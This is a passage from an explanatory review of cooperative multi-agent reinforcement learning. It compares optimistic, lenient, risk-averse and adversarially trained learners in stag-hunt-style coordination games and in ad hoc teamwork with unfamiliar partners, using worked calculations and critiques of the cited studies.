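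The same bias makes the learner overvalue options that occasionally give high rewards by luck. Suppose a third option gives a reward of 8 a quarter of the time and −2 otherwise, averaging 0.5. A hysteretic learner with *r* = 0.1 values it at about 5.7, more than the 5 it would get by cooperating with a perfectly reliable partner. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) confirms that hysteretic learners tend to drift to poor policies when random rewards mislead them this way.

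Lenient learning is designed to avoid the problem by making the learner less forgiving over time. The learner keeps a "temperature" *T* for each action in each situation and lowers it each time it tries that action in that situation. It ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − exp(−*KT*), where *K* is a constant the designer chooses. With *K* = 2, it ignores 86% of disappointing results at a temperature of 1 and 18% at a temperature of 0.1. In the stag hunt, this drop in temperature raises its threshold from about 0.24 to 0.66. The agent is therefore lenient while its partner is probably still exploring, and close to neutral once the agent has enough experience to judge.

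Palmer and colleagues adapted leniency to deep neural networks and tested it on pairs of agents that had to carry an object together, in some versions through narrow passages. Hysteretic agents did well when the same result always earned the same reward, but lenient agents were more likely to learn the best joint behaviour when rewards were random. Earlier critics of leniency complained that the method learns slowly, needs careful tuning and has to store a temperature for every situation and action.

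### Starting bold and becoming neutral

More recent methods apply the same idea by changing agents' attitude to risk during training. In *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2023) use agents that learn a distribution of possible rewards for each action instead of one average. Early in training, the agents score each action by only the best part of its distribution. They gradually widen that part until it covers the whole distribution, which makes them risk-neutral.

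In the stag hunt, an agent that averages the best fraction *f* of outcomes has a threshold of 0.7*f*. Some agents in the study started with the top 1%, which would mean a threshold of 0.007. Such an agent will try the crate with almost any partner. Its threshold then climbs steadily to 0.7, so cooperation lasts only if the partner has become reliable by then.

Oh and colleagues tested the method in a grid game in which eight predators hunt eight prey. Two predators that catch a prey together earn 10, while one that catches it alone loses 2. Neutral predators learned to avoid the penalty but not to hunt together. In a harder version with rabbits worth 1, they caught only rabbits. Predators that stayed bold did about as well as those that started bold and became neutral on a large grid with rabbits, but they did poorly on a smaller one, and without rabbits they were sometimes worse than neutral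 predators. The predators that started bold and became neutral did well in all of these settings, though each result comes from only three training runs.

The best length for the bold phase depends on the task. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, a longer phase helped in very hard scenarios but hurt in an easy one, which suggests that forgiveness can hurt performance when there is little left to discover.

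These methods were mostly rules of thumb until Zhang and colleagues connected optimism to risk measures. With the entropic measure, the optimistic evaluation of the team described earlier is identical to a bold agent's score. An ordinary policy gradient weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual result. The optimistic version weights it by an exponential of the advantage, so unusually good joint actions count for much more. As the boldness parameter approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary policy-gradient learning.

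The resulting algorithm uses only what each agent can observe, which is its own action, the shared reward and the next situation. In a one-step game, an agent averages exp(0.2 × reward) for each action and picks the action with the larger average. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, going to the crate averages (exp(1) + exp(−1))/2 ≈ 1.54. The safe reward of 2 gives exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, so the agent goes to the crate. If the partner's cooperation rate fell to 40%, the crate's average would drop to 1.31 and the agent would play safe.

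In longer tasks, the agent also multiplies in an exponential estimate of what comes next. This shortcut is exact only if each joint action always leads to the same next situation. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the agent is optimistic about what the agents do but averages over luck. With random transitions, their algorithm would make the agent optimistic about luck as well.

The researchers first tested the idea in a small grid world where the best meeting point carried a penalty of 10 if one agent strayed from it. Neutral learners mostly settled at a safer, less rewarding point, and optimistic ones at the best point. In this test, the researchers calculated every value exactly instead of estimating it from experience.

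The second test was harder and less conclusive. Two agents had to keep a ball centred on a table they both held. Over ten runs, the best optimistic learner scored 169.2 on average, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. With so few runs, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The optimistic learner's scores varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 1.6, against 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning), so its main benefit here may have been consistency.

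Optimism does not remove the safe equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues prove that once every agent's policy is deterministic, the points where optimistic learning can stop are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. An optimistic learner exaggerates the chance that its partner will go to the crate, so optimism has no effect if the partner never goes there. Optimism therefore has to influence learning early, while both agents still try both actions.

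Developers who control both agents can also change the game during training. Tang and colleagues train many pairs on randomly altered payoffs, test all of them in the original game and keep the best. They prove that if the altered payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the chance that none of *N* pairs discovers joint hunting is at most 0.6^*N*, which is under 1% for ten pairs. The agents need no special attitude to risk, but the method doesn't help an agent whose partner was trained by someone else.

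### When optimism is a mistake

A learner that ends up alone at the crate cannot tell from that one result why its partner didn't come. The partner may have been exploring, in which case patience will probably help, or it may be unreliable and likely to stay that way. Suppose the partner cooperates 40% of the time and never changes. A hysteretic learner with *r* = 0.1 estimates the value of cooperation at 3.7, so it keeps going to the crate, although its actual average there is −1. It earns 3 less per round than it would by playing safe, and more experience does not correct the mistake.

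A schedule limits this loss because the agent eventually judges the partner by average results. It works best when the bold phase ends at about the time the partner stops exploring, which a designer can arrange when training both agents. An agent that meets a partner with an unknown history can't plan this timing, so it should probably be bold only while the partner's rate of cooperation keeps rising.

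Some evidence favours caution even within teams that train together. In *RMIX*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained StarCraft II teams whose members scored actions by the worst part of their reward distributions, with a predictor that adjusted each agent's caution at each moment. These teams clearly outperformed the leading risk-neutral methods on many tasks. The researchers argue that optimistic actions by a few agents can ruin a joint plan, as when someone moves recklessly during a hostage rescue. In such tasks, much of the danger comes from the opponents, and a cautious agent can guard against it without abandoning its team. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the cautious action is to act alone. In tasks where one agent's effort is enough, caution can even make an agent do more of the work.

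What an agent learns with one partner also affects how it copes with another. In the dynamic stag hunt of *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the less cautious pairs reached team returns of about 60 and the most cautious about 20. Adding noise to the partner's behaviour sharply reduced the less cautious agents' returns, while the cautious agents kept most of theirs. Caution is not necessarily better overall, because a pair that earns 60 can lose two thirds of its return and still match a pair that keeps all of its 20.

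### Keeping cooperation once a pair has found it

Learners may need different attitudes to find the joint reward and to keep it. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, argue that optimistic methods are good at finding it but not at keeping it. After a pair has learned to cooperate, a few random safe choices by one agent can make the other less willing to cooperate, which lowers the first agent's reward from cooperating. They call this the "Optimist's Hangover" and claim that neutral learners never recover once cooperation falls below the threshold.

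The table of updates above supports part of this claim. Two agents that have both fallen below 0.7 will push each other further down. But if only one has fallen and its partner still cooperates 90% of the time, the slope is +2 and the fallen agent will climb back. In Ganguly and colleagues' formula for the collapse, cooperation also sinks towards the threshold without ever crossing it. Random fluctuations have to push it across, so collapse is possible but not certain.

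Their second claim is that caution about rewards makes matters worse. They approximate a cautious agent's score as its average reward minus *b* times the standard deviation, where *b* measures caution. When the partner cooperates with probability *q*, the reward from cooperating averages 10*q* − 5 and has a standard deviation of 10√(*q*(1 − *q*)). The agent is indifferent when

10*q* − 5 − 10*b*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) = 2

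and dividing by 10 gives

*q* − *b*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) = 0.7.

With *b* = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.78, so it is correct that this agent needs a more reliable partner than a neutral agent does. The entropic measure led to the same conclusion earlier. However, the paper's formula for the new threshold divides the increase by the spread of the payoffs, which is 10 here. This division is an error, because the spread has already cancelled out. The formula gives a threshold of 0.71, which greatly understates the harm from caution.

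### Damping the cooperative update

The paper's remedy is to apply caution to the learning process instead of the rewards. The agent keeps a running estimate of how often its partner cooperates, *q̂*, and multiplies every update that follows a cooperative action by

*τ* = 1/(1 + *kq̂*(1 − *q̂*))

where *k* sets the strength of the damping. Updates that follow a safe action stay at full strength. The damping is strongest when the partner is least predictable, at *q̂* = 0.5. With *k* = 1, *τ* is 0.8 at that point and about 0.95 when the partner cooperates 95% of the time. The full algorithm raises *k* when rewards are falling and lowers it when they recover.

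Ganguly and colleagues claim that damping lowers the cooperation threshold. Whether it does depends on the baseline, the reward level that the learner treats as normal. An action that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes less likely. Let *B* be the baseline and *C* = 10*q* − 5 the average reward from cooperating. Apart from a positive factor that does not affect its direction, the expected change in the agent's willingness to cooperate is

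*τ*(*C* − *B*) − (2 − *B*).

The first part comes from cooperative actions and the second from safe ones. Suppose the baseline is exact, meaning that it equals the policy's current average reward, *B* = *xC* + 2(1 − *x*). Then *C* − *B* = (1 − *x*)(*C* − 2) and 2 − *B* = −*x*(*C* − 2), so the expected change becomes

(*C* − 2)(*x* + *τ*(1 − *x*)).

The second bracket is always positive, so the direction of the update depends only on whether *C* is above 2. This happens when *q* is above 0.7, with or without damping. Damping affects only the speed of learning, and only slightly. When *k* = 1, an agent that cooperates 80% of the time with a partner at the threshold learns about 3% more slowly.

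The result changes if the baseline is not exact, and the paper's algorithm uses the average of past rewards. Setting the expected change to zero then gives a threshold of

*q* = 0.7 − *k*(*B* − 2)*q*(1 − *q*)/10.

The threshold falls only if the baseline is above the safe reward of 2. Suppose a pair has been cooperating well, averaging a reward of 4.5, but the partner's rate then drops to 65%. With *k* = 1, the threshold is about 0.64, so the agent keeps cooperating. If the baseline were exact, it would start to withdraw. A bad start raises the threshold instead. For two agents that have been choosing at random, the average reward is 1 and the threshold is 0.72.

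Damping with this baseline therefore makes the agent more likely to stick with what worked in the past. This can help a successful pair through a run of poor results, which is the paper's stated aim, but it makes cooperation slightly harder to discover. The effect also fades as new results bring the average down. Damping may also help because smaller updates are less likely to push a pair below the threshold by chance, though a lower learning rate would do much the same.

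The paper's predictions overstate the effect. Its theorem gives a damped threshold of 0.679 for this game when *k* = 1, which is correct only if the baseline is about 3. A table in the paper gives 0.58, but no baseline could produce that value with *k* = 1. Even a baseline of 5, the highest reward in the game, would lower the threshold only to 0.63.

### What the experiments support

One experiment compares learners with different attitudes to risk when the partner's behaviour is noisy. With 40% noise, cautious learners ended with a cooperation rate of about 0.5, while neutral and bold ones stayed above 0.9. This fits the first derivation. If the noise means that an otherwise loyal partner acts at random 40% of the time, the partner still cooperates 80% of the time. That is enough for a neutral learner, but the two cautious learners, with *b* = 1 and *b* = 2, would need a partner that cooperates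 about 94% and 98% of the time. However, neutral learners kept cooperating in this test, which counts against the claim that their cooperation collapses.

The main experiment adds damping to PPO. Over 3,000 episodes, ordinary PPO cooperated about 63% of the time, while the damped learner settled on stable cooperation. When the researchers added more noise to the partner's behaviour, the damped learner still cooperated more than 92% of the time and ordinary PPO about 75%. A learner with the opposite setting, which amplifies cooperative updates, cooperated only about 10% of the time.

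The 92% cooperation rate was probably not the right one. The partner in this experiment did not learn. At every step, the researchers drew its strategy from a normal distribution and converted it into probabilities. If the draw favors neither action, the partner cooperates half the time on average. With the paper's stag hunt payoffs, which are the same as ours, a learner that always cooperates with such a partner earns an average of 0 per round, instead of 2 for playing safe. The pair's total rises from 0.5 to 3.5, because the learner no longer leaves the partner alone at the crate. Judged by its own reward, though, the learner should play safe. The paper's theory does not predict cooperation here either, since both of its figures for the damped threshold are above one half.

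The paper's labels make its results harder to interpret. It uses one symbol, *β*, for both caution about rewards and the strength of damping. It first defines positive values as risk-averse, but in the main experiment it calls the damped learner, with *β* = 1, "risk-seeking". In the comparison of attitudes, it calls learners with *β* = 1 "risk-averse" again. Readers who rely on the labels could conclude that boldness produced the 92%, but the successful learner was the one that reacted less to the results of cooperating.

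All the training took place in one small game, and the only comparison was with ordinary PPO. Hysteretic and lenient learners would be a more demanding comparison, especially with partners that learn. In a workshop version of the paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot tell from its partner's actions alone whether the partner is exploring or has changed its policy. Damping treats two partners with the same recent record alike, so it does not solve this problem. A useful test would pair the damped learner with one partner that explores at first and then becomes reliable, and with another that never becomes reliable.

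## Training agents for partners they have not met

An agent that learns with one partner adapts to that partner's habits, which the next partner may not share. Developers have two main ways to prepare for this. They can train the agent with a somewhat worse version of the same partner, which teaches it to cope with lapses. Or they can train it with a varied population of partners, which can teach it to cope with different kinds of partner as well, provided the population includes similar ones.

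### Practising with a worse partner

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* uses the imagined adversary described earlier in a training method called strategically risk-averse policy optimization (SRPO). Each agent practises the task with an adversary, a separate policy that takes the partner's place. The agent then adjusts its policy to increase its reward, while the adversary adjusts its own to reduce the agent's reward. As before, the adversary receives a penalty for departing from the partner's real behaviour, which here means the partner's current policy. That policy keeps changing because the partner is also learning, with an adversary of its own.

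Ordinary adversarial training has no such penalty, so the adversary can do anything, and the agent tends to become overcautious. Training is also often unstable. The stag hunt shows how much the penalty matters. With *t* = 0.2, an adversary standing in for a partner that cooperates 99% of the time will cooperate 93% of the time. That is well above the 70% threshold, so the agent keeps going to the crate. If the partner cooperates 80% of the time, the adversary lowers that to 35%, as calculated earlier, and the agent learns to play safe.

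The penalty also limits what the agent can prepare for. The adversary can make the partner's occasional lapses more frequent but cannot introduce new ones. SRPO keeps some randomness in every policy, so every action remains possible, but an agent trained with a reliable partner still gets little practice with a very unreliable one.

### Why caution can increase effort

A formula explains why moderate caution helped the two robots that push an object towards a target. If the target is at distance *a*, each robot pushes with an average force of

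*a* / (3 − *tε*/2)

where *ε* measures how much the robots' pushes vary at random. (The main text of the paper leaves out the division by 2, but the derivation in its appendix requires it.) Neutral robots have *t* = 0 and push *a*/3 each. When *tε* = 1, they push 0.4*a* each, which is the best equal effort for both.

With the earlier target of 9, the best reply to a push of *b* is (9 − *b*)/2. Each cautious robot pushes 3.6 because it acts as if its partner will push only 1.8, half of the partner's actual push. Each robot's combined penalty for distance and effort is then 8.1, compared with 9 for neutral robots. These figures exclude the penalty from random variation, which caution does not change. As *tε* approaches 2, the push approaches 4.5 and the penalty rises to about 10.1. When *tε* is 2 or more, the imagined adversary can lower the robot's score without limit, and the formula no longer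 applies.

In tasks of this form, the shared reward depends on the players' total effort, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The paper proves that more caution always raises the expected shared reward in all such tasks, as long as the scores stay finite. The theorem does not count what each player loses by making the effort, so it does not guarantee that the players are better off.

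### What the free-riding theorem guarantees

The earlier theorem that enough caution limits free-riding assumes two players with a finite set of actions. They receive the same reward, which stays the same if they swap actions, and each pays a private cost that depends only on its own action. Both are cautious to the same degree and choose partly at random. If

*t* > *C*/*δ*²

then no equilibrium exists in which their expected costs differ by more than *δ*. The constant *C* depends on the rewards, the costs and the amount of randomness. To guarantee half the gap, the players need four times the caution.

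In the proof, random choice gives every action some minimum probability, so the adversary can imitate any partner, however bad, at a limited penalty. That penalty shrinks to almost nothing as *t* grows, and each player ends up close to the choice that does best against the worst possible partner. Because the game is symmetric, both players make nearly the same choice and incur nearly the same loss.

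In the blocked aisle, that choice is to clear the aisle, and in the stag hunt it is to play safe. The stag hunt fits the theorem's assumptions, since we can rewrite it as a shared reward of 12 when both robots go to the crate and 2 otherwise, minus a private cost of 7 for going. But the theorem rules out only unequal effort, so it allows both robots to stay with the small boxes and contribute nothing. The other theorem, on shared rewards, does not apply to the stag hunt because it covers efforts that are strategic substitutes, and efforts at the crate are strategic complements. Neither result is a reason to expect SRPO to produce joint hunting, and the proof suggests that enough caution would prevent it.

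### SRPO in practice

The researchers compared SRPO with independent PPO (IPPO), a standard method in which each agent runs PPO on its own experience. Their first test was a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Both agents gained 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in the pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision. Since one agent can do all the carrying, the task resembles the blocked aisle.

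IPPO always ended with one agent doing the work while the other avoided moving. Each pair scored reasonably well, but two idle agents from different pairs did badly together. With SRPO, both agents worked, scored higher in training than the IPPO pairs, and did about as well with partners from other training runs. In tests of different values of *t*, free-riding disappeared above a certain level of caution.

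In a game of tag where two chasers share a reward for catching a runner, SRPO's chasers scored slightly lower than IPPO's in training. With an unfamiliar partner or runner, however, IPPO's scores dropped sharply while SRPO's hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at training scores would have chosen the less reliable method.

The third test was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Agents trained together can develop a private code for those hints. In a reduced version for four players, the performance of SRPO agents again dropped less than that of IPPO agents when they met new partners. The researchers set *t* to 0.01 here and to 10 in the other tests, so a developer would probably have to tune it for each task. Earlier work had found that training Hanabi agents to act more randomly helped them play with strangers. The same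 change did not help enough in the kitchen or in tag, which suggests that the adversary helps in a way that added randomness alone does not.

The last test used language models with between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Two models answered a school mathematics problem, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. A problem counted as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. SRPO beat IPPO in all six pairings of models that had not trained together. The largest gain in accuracy, from 0.711 to 0.848, came from pairing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one. The other five gains were between 0.017 and 0.043. Each accuracy is a single figure with no range across training runs, so the small gains could be due to chance.

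The models also worked with an untrained partner that was often wrong. SRPO raised their own accuracy by 0.016 to 0.084. Their answers before any discussion were about as accurate under both methods, so SRPO seems to have changed how the models used their partner's reasoning more than how well they reasoned alone.

Most of these tasks suit SRPO because an agent can protect itself by doing more of the work or by checking its partner's reasoning. None of them offers a safe solo reward as an alternative to a joint one. The experiments compare SRPO only with IPPO, so we cannot tell whether training with a varied population would have prepared the agents equally well.

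### Training with a varied population

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents with partners that have different preferences. In their two-player cooking game, each partner gives its own reward a weight of 1 and its teammate's reward a weight between −0.2 and 1.2. A partner with a negative weight is mildly spiteful, and one with a weight above 1 values its teammate's reward more than its own. Another number, between 0.1 and 2, multiplies any negative reward, so some partners count losses double and others almost ignore them. The researchers trained ten such partners in small separate groups so that each group could develop its own habits. They then built a second population the same way and kept it for testing.

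The usual next step is to train the agent with partners drawn at random from the population. The agent then does well on average if future partners come in the same proportions, but it can do very badly with an uncommon partner. Villin and colleagues therefore add an adversary that changes how often the agent meets each partner during training. The partners keep their own policies, whereas in SRPO the adversary makes one partner behave worse.

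The adversary can follow a worst-case rule, which favours the partners with whom the agent currently earns least, or a regret rule, which favours those with whom the agent falls furthest short of what the best reply to them would earn. Some partners are so unhelpful that every agent earns little with them. An adversary following the worst-case rule can devote most of the training to such partners, while one following the regret rule ignores them because the agent could not earn more with them.

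### How the two rules differ in a stag hunt

Suppose the population for our stag hunt consists of one partner that always cooperates and one that always plays safe. An agent that cooperates with probability *x* earns 2 + 3*x* on average with the cooperator and 2 − 7*x* with the safe player. An agent following the worst-case rule maximises the lower of these amounts, so it sets *x* to zero and always plays safe.

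The best reply would earn 5 with the cooperator and 2 with the safe player, so the agent's regret is 3(1 − *x*) with the cooperator and 7*x* with the safe player. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 0.3. The regret rule therefore cooperates 30% of the time, and its regret is 2.1 with either partner.

A regret of 2.1 is still high, because the agent has to choose without knowing which partner it has. If the same pair plays ten rounds, the agent can test its partner by cooperating in the first round and then copying what the partner did. It then has no regret with the cooperator and loses 7 once with the safe player, or 0.7 a round. If the agent can see its partner's choice even while playing safe, it can play safe in the first round and watch. It then misses a gain of 3 with the cooperator, or 0.3 a round, and loses nothing with the safe player.

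With either partner, watching first does at least as well as always playing safe, and with the cooperator it raises the average reward from 2 to 4.7. Yet the worst-case rule ranks the two strategies equally, because both earn 2 a round with the safe player. If an adversary keeps choosing the safe player as the partner, the agent may never learn what to do with a cooperator.

However, watching first works badly when both players do it. Two copies of an agent that watches first would each see the other play safe and then never cooperate. Two copies that test by cooperating would earn 5 each from the first round. Villin and colleagues include copies of the agent among its training partners, so it has a chance to discover this problem.

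The length of the partnership also determines how many cooperators a population needs before the test is worthwhile on average. Compared with always playing safe, testing gains 3 in every round with a cooperator and loses 7 once with a safe player. Over *n* rounds, it pays if the share of cooperators is at least

7 / (7 + 3*n*).

For a single round the threshold is 0.7, as before. It falls to 0.19 for ten rounds and 0.10 for twenty, so an agent that expects a long partnership can reasonably test a partner that probably won't cooperate.

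### What the population experiments found

Villin and colleagues first tried their method on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player scored 4 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. The training partners followed nine hand-written strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. The 512 test partners followed random variations on these strategies.

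The table shows results with unseen partners in this game and in the cooking game, where each delivered soup earns both players 20 points. "Equal mix" means training with every partner equally often.

| Training | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst | Cooking: largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
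| Regret rule | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal mix | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst-case rule produced an agent that mostly defected. This guaranteed it 3 points over three rounds, but two copies of the agent would earn only 3 each instead of 12, which accounts for the regret of 9. Because the agent had faced a constant defector, it had not learned how to respond to cooperation. The regret rule guaranteed slightly fewer points but halved the largest regret. Self-play did worse on average than choosing at random, which scored 7.47.

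The cooking results favour the worst-case rule. It had a higher average score than the regret rule, and the two were about equal on the worst score and the largest regret, given the variation between the three training runs. The worst-case rule also did clearly better with the partners supplied by Melting Pot, a public collection of multi-agent tests. Its average there was 273.8 and its worst score 224.9, compared with 206.8 and 148.7 for the regret rule.

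The difference between the games probably comes from what the agent can learn from its worst partner. Extra practice with a clumsy cook teaches the agent useful skills because the cook is still worth helping, while practice with a constant defector teaches it only to defect. The adversary also seems to have sped up learning in the kitchen. In one layout, the agent trained on an equal mix still scored close to zero with at least one partner at the end of training. In a stag hunt, the worst partner never comes to the crate, much like a constant defector, so the prisoner's dilemma is the better guide and regret is the safer rule.

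Regret is harder to measure, though, because it requires knowing the best possible score with each partner. We can calculate that score in a one-round game, but in a kitchen researchers have to estimate it by training an agent for that one partner. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and large comparison of methods for ad hoc teamwork, found that these estimates are often too low. Agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored an agent trained for that partner alone, probably because skills learned with easier partners carried over. If the estimate for a difficult partner is too low, the agent will seem to have little left to learn, and the regret rule will move on to other partners too early. This may be partly why the regret rule fell behind in the kitchen.

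Villin and colleagues also prove that an agent's worst score with new partners cannot fall far below its worst score in training if each new partner is similar enough to a training partner. The largest drop the theorem allows grows with the square of the number of steps. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment it is 0.5 × 3² × 5/2 = 11.25 points, but the guaranteed score in training was 3 and no player can score below zero. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this case, and the evidence that the agent does well with new partners comes only from the experiment.

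### Learning when to work alone

In most of these kitchens, helping is always the right choice, so the agent only has to learn how to help, but an agent facing a joint risk also has to learn when. Taylor-Davies and colleagues study this choice in a game where two agents earn 1 for reaching the same corner of a grid if both value that corner. Either agent can instead earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. Once an agent reaches a corner or the centre, it can't leave. The agent sees a noisy signal of which corners its partner values.

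A lone visit to a corner earns nothing, so going there is worthwhile if the partner is at least 20% likely to come. With such a low threshold, an agent that is unsure of its partner's goals should usually try the corner. When the two agents had no goal in common, the main problem was too much cooperation, with the PPO agent choosing the centre less than 30% of the time. If a lone visit to the corner were heavily penalised, as in our stag hunt, the same behaviour would lose much more reward.

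The researchers' own method, GRILL, trains an agent in two stages. The agent first learns how to reach goals by imitating recorded behaviour, on the reasoning that everyone reaches an apple in the same way whether or not they want it. It then learns by trial and error which goal to pursue with which partner. In a fruit-collecting version of level-based foraging, the agent pursued rewarding, achievable goals more than 90% of the time. It earned more than agents trained with the other methods, mainly because it wasted less effort on futile goals. However, it was too reluctant to cooperate when its partner shared its goals, slightly more so than the other agents.

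A second version of GRILL also learned to predict the partner's actions. This raised the average reward by 5.5% when the signal of the partner's goals was clear, by 95.2% when it was much noisier, and by 142.6% when there was no signal. An agent gets no such signal of its partner's attitude to risk, so predicting the partner's actions may be especially useful in a stag hunt.

*JaxAHT* reports more mixed results for such partner models. They helped in kitchens, where the agent's best move depends on whether its partner is carrying onions or delivering dishes. They made no clear difference in level-based foraging and lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi. The foraging result seems to conflict with GRILL's, but partners in *JaxAHT* always share the agent's reward, whereas partners in GRILL's version may want different fruit. A partner model appears to help when partners differ in ways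 that the agent cannot see directly and that change its best response. Otherwise, it may just make learning harder.

### Do training partners resemble real ones?

The training population shapes what an agent expects of its partners as well as what it can do. If half the training partners in a one-round stag hunt cooperate, the agent will learn to play safe, since 0.5 is below its threshold of 0.7. If 80% cooperate, it will learn to go to the crate. The mix of partners in effect sets the agent's estimate of *p*, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

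Researchers often generate training partners by letting agents learn together. In the stag hunt, this would bias the population towards safe play. As we saw earlier, only about 18% of neutral, selfish pairs learn to cooperate if they start from random probabilities and learn in small steps. An agent trained with such a population would play safe in a single round. Over ten rounds, testing its partner would still not quite be worthwhile, because that requires 19% of partners to cooperate. The agent might then refuse to cooperate with people who would have gone to the crate. A designer can avoid this by setting the share of cooperators directly, using data on how real partners behave.

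Giving training partners different preferences also does not ensure that they will behave differently. Villin and colleagues give their partners different degrees of aversion to negative rewards, but their cooking game produces hardly any. During training, each partner earned points for its own deliveries and for putting tomatoes in the pot, and lost none for failed attempts. Only a spiteful partner could receive a negative reward, when its teammate earned something. The population therefore varied in how much partners valued each other's rewards, but hardly at all in caution. To produce cautious and bold partners, the training task has to contain a joint action that can go wrong.

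*JaxAHT* checks the variety of partners in two ways. It pairs each partner with agents trained for the others, to test whether different partners call for different replies, and it trains a classifier to tell partners apart by their behaviour. Partners that call for the same reply add little to a population, however differently they behave. If partners behave almost identically but seem to need different replies, this may only mean that the replies are fragile. The library also includes partners based on human play, for which *JaxAHT* collected 1,299 games of level-based foraging from 180 people.

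Better training partners matter only if an agent that does well with them also does well with people. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) provide one of the more direct tests of this in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*. They trained a cooking agent with 16 simulated partners of different styles and skill levels. The agent learned a small set of distinct ways to respond and chose among them based on what its partner did. The researchers then tested it with new simulated partners, a model trained to imitate people, and 24 people. The next table compares its average score in each of five kitchens with that of an older method, HiPT, when both were paired with the same people.

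| Kitchen | New simulated partners | Model imitating people | People | People with HiPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 149 | 118 | 80 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 141 | 124 | 198 | 136 |
| Coordination Ring | 115 | 97 | 60 | 46 |
| Counter Circuit | 60 | 44 | 63 | 40 |
| Forced Coordination | 44 | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The new agent beat HiPT in every kitchen and with every kind of partner, so tests with simulated partners correctly predicted which method would work better with people. They were much less accurate at predicting how well it would work. Scores in Coordination Ring were about half as high with people as with simulated partners, while scores in Asymmetric Advantages were higher. Using the imitation model did not solve this problem, since Cramped Room again appeared to be the easiest kitchen, but people did best in Asymmetric Advantages. A developer can therefore use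 simulated partners to compare training methods, but should measure an agent's performance with people before relying on it.

These partners varied in style and skill, but all aimed to make the same soups, and none faced a real choice between a safe reward and a joint risk. We therefore have little evidence on whether training with partners that vary in caution prepares an agent for cautious people. The partners that Smith and Zhang generated from a range of prospect-theory parameters would be a natural starting point, with parameters fitted to choices in a similar task.

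The partners used to train an agent for joint risks should also include some whose willingness to take the risk depends on what the agent has done. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, some partners copied the agent's last move or cooperated until it defected, so the agent could learn that it would lose their cooperation by defecting. A cautious partner in a stag hunt may become willing to go to the crate after seeing its teammate go there several times. An agent trained only with partners who always cooperate or always play safe has no chance to learn that its reliability can change what its partner does.

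## Encouraging a cautious partner and limiting a selfish one

When an AI teammate works with the same partner repeatedly, its choices affect what the partner will be willing to do later. How the teammate should use that influence depends on why the partner holds back. Withdrawing cooperation can make selfish behaviour unprofitable, but it also gives a cautious partner more evidence that the teammate is unreliable.

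### Two effects of withdrawing

Suppose the teammate plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. A cautious partner (*t* = 0.2) has seen the teammate at the crate in 18 of the last 20 rounds. That puts the chance that the teammate will come at 90%, just above the 87% the partner needs. But in the latest round, the partner stayed away by mistake.

The teammate copies the mistake and stays with the small boxes, so the partner waits at the crate alone. The partner has now seen the teammate come 18 times in 21, or 86%, and decides to play safe. The teammate returns for one round, copying the partner's last trip to the crate, but its record is then 19 in 22, still only 86%. From then on both play safe and earn 2 a round instead of 5. A neutral partner needs only 70%, so with the same record it would have gone back to the crate and the pair would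 have recovered.

Withdrawal works better in the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Over ten rounds, a selfish partner can earn 50 by always defecting against a teammate that always cooperates. If the teammate defects in every round after the partner's first defection, the partner earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. That total of 14 is less than the 30 it would get from steady cooperation.

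Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so players need strategies that respond to past behaviour to sustain it. In the stag hunt, they add, the best outcome is already an equilibrium, and threats cannot create a better one. Before withdrawing, a teammate should therefore check whether its partner is afraid or selfish, for example with the tests described earlier.

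### Going first

The simplest way for the teammate to reassure a cautious partner is to go to the crate in the partner's view. The partner then chooses between a sure 5 for joining and a sure 2 for not joining, so it should join whatever its attitude to risk, even if it is extremely pessimistic. This also works with a selfish partner, since joining gives it more. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a selfish partner that sees the teammate cooperate can safely defect and take 5 instead of 3.

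The first mover now bears the risk. If the partner doesn't follow, perhaps because it cannot lift the crate or has not noticed the teammate, the teammate gets −5. Going first is worthwhile for a neutral teammate if the partner is at least 70% likely to follow. This is the same threshold as before, but the partner's doubts about the teammate no longer lower that likelihood.

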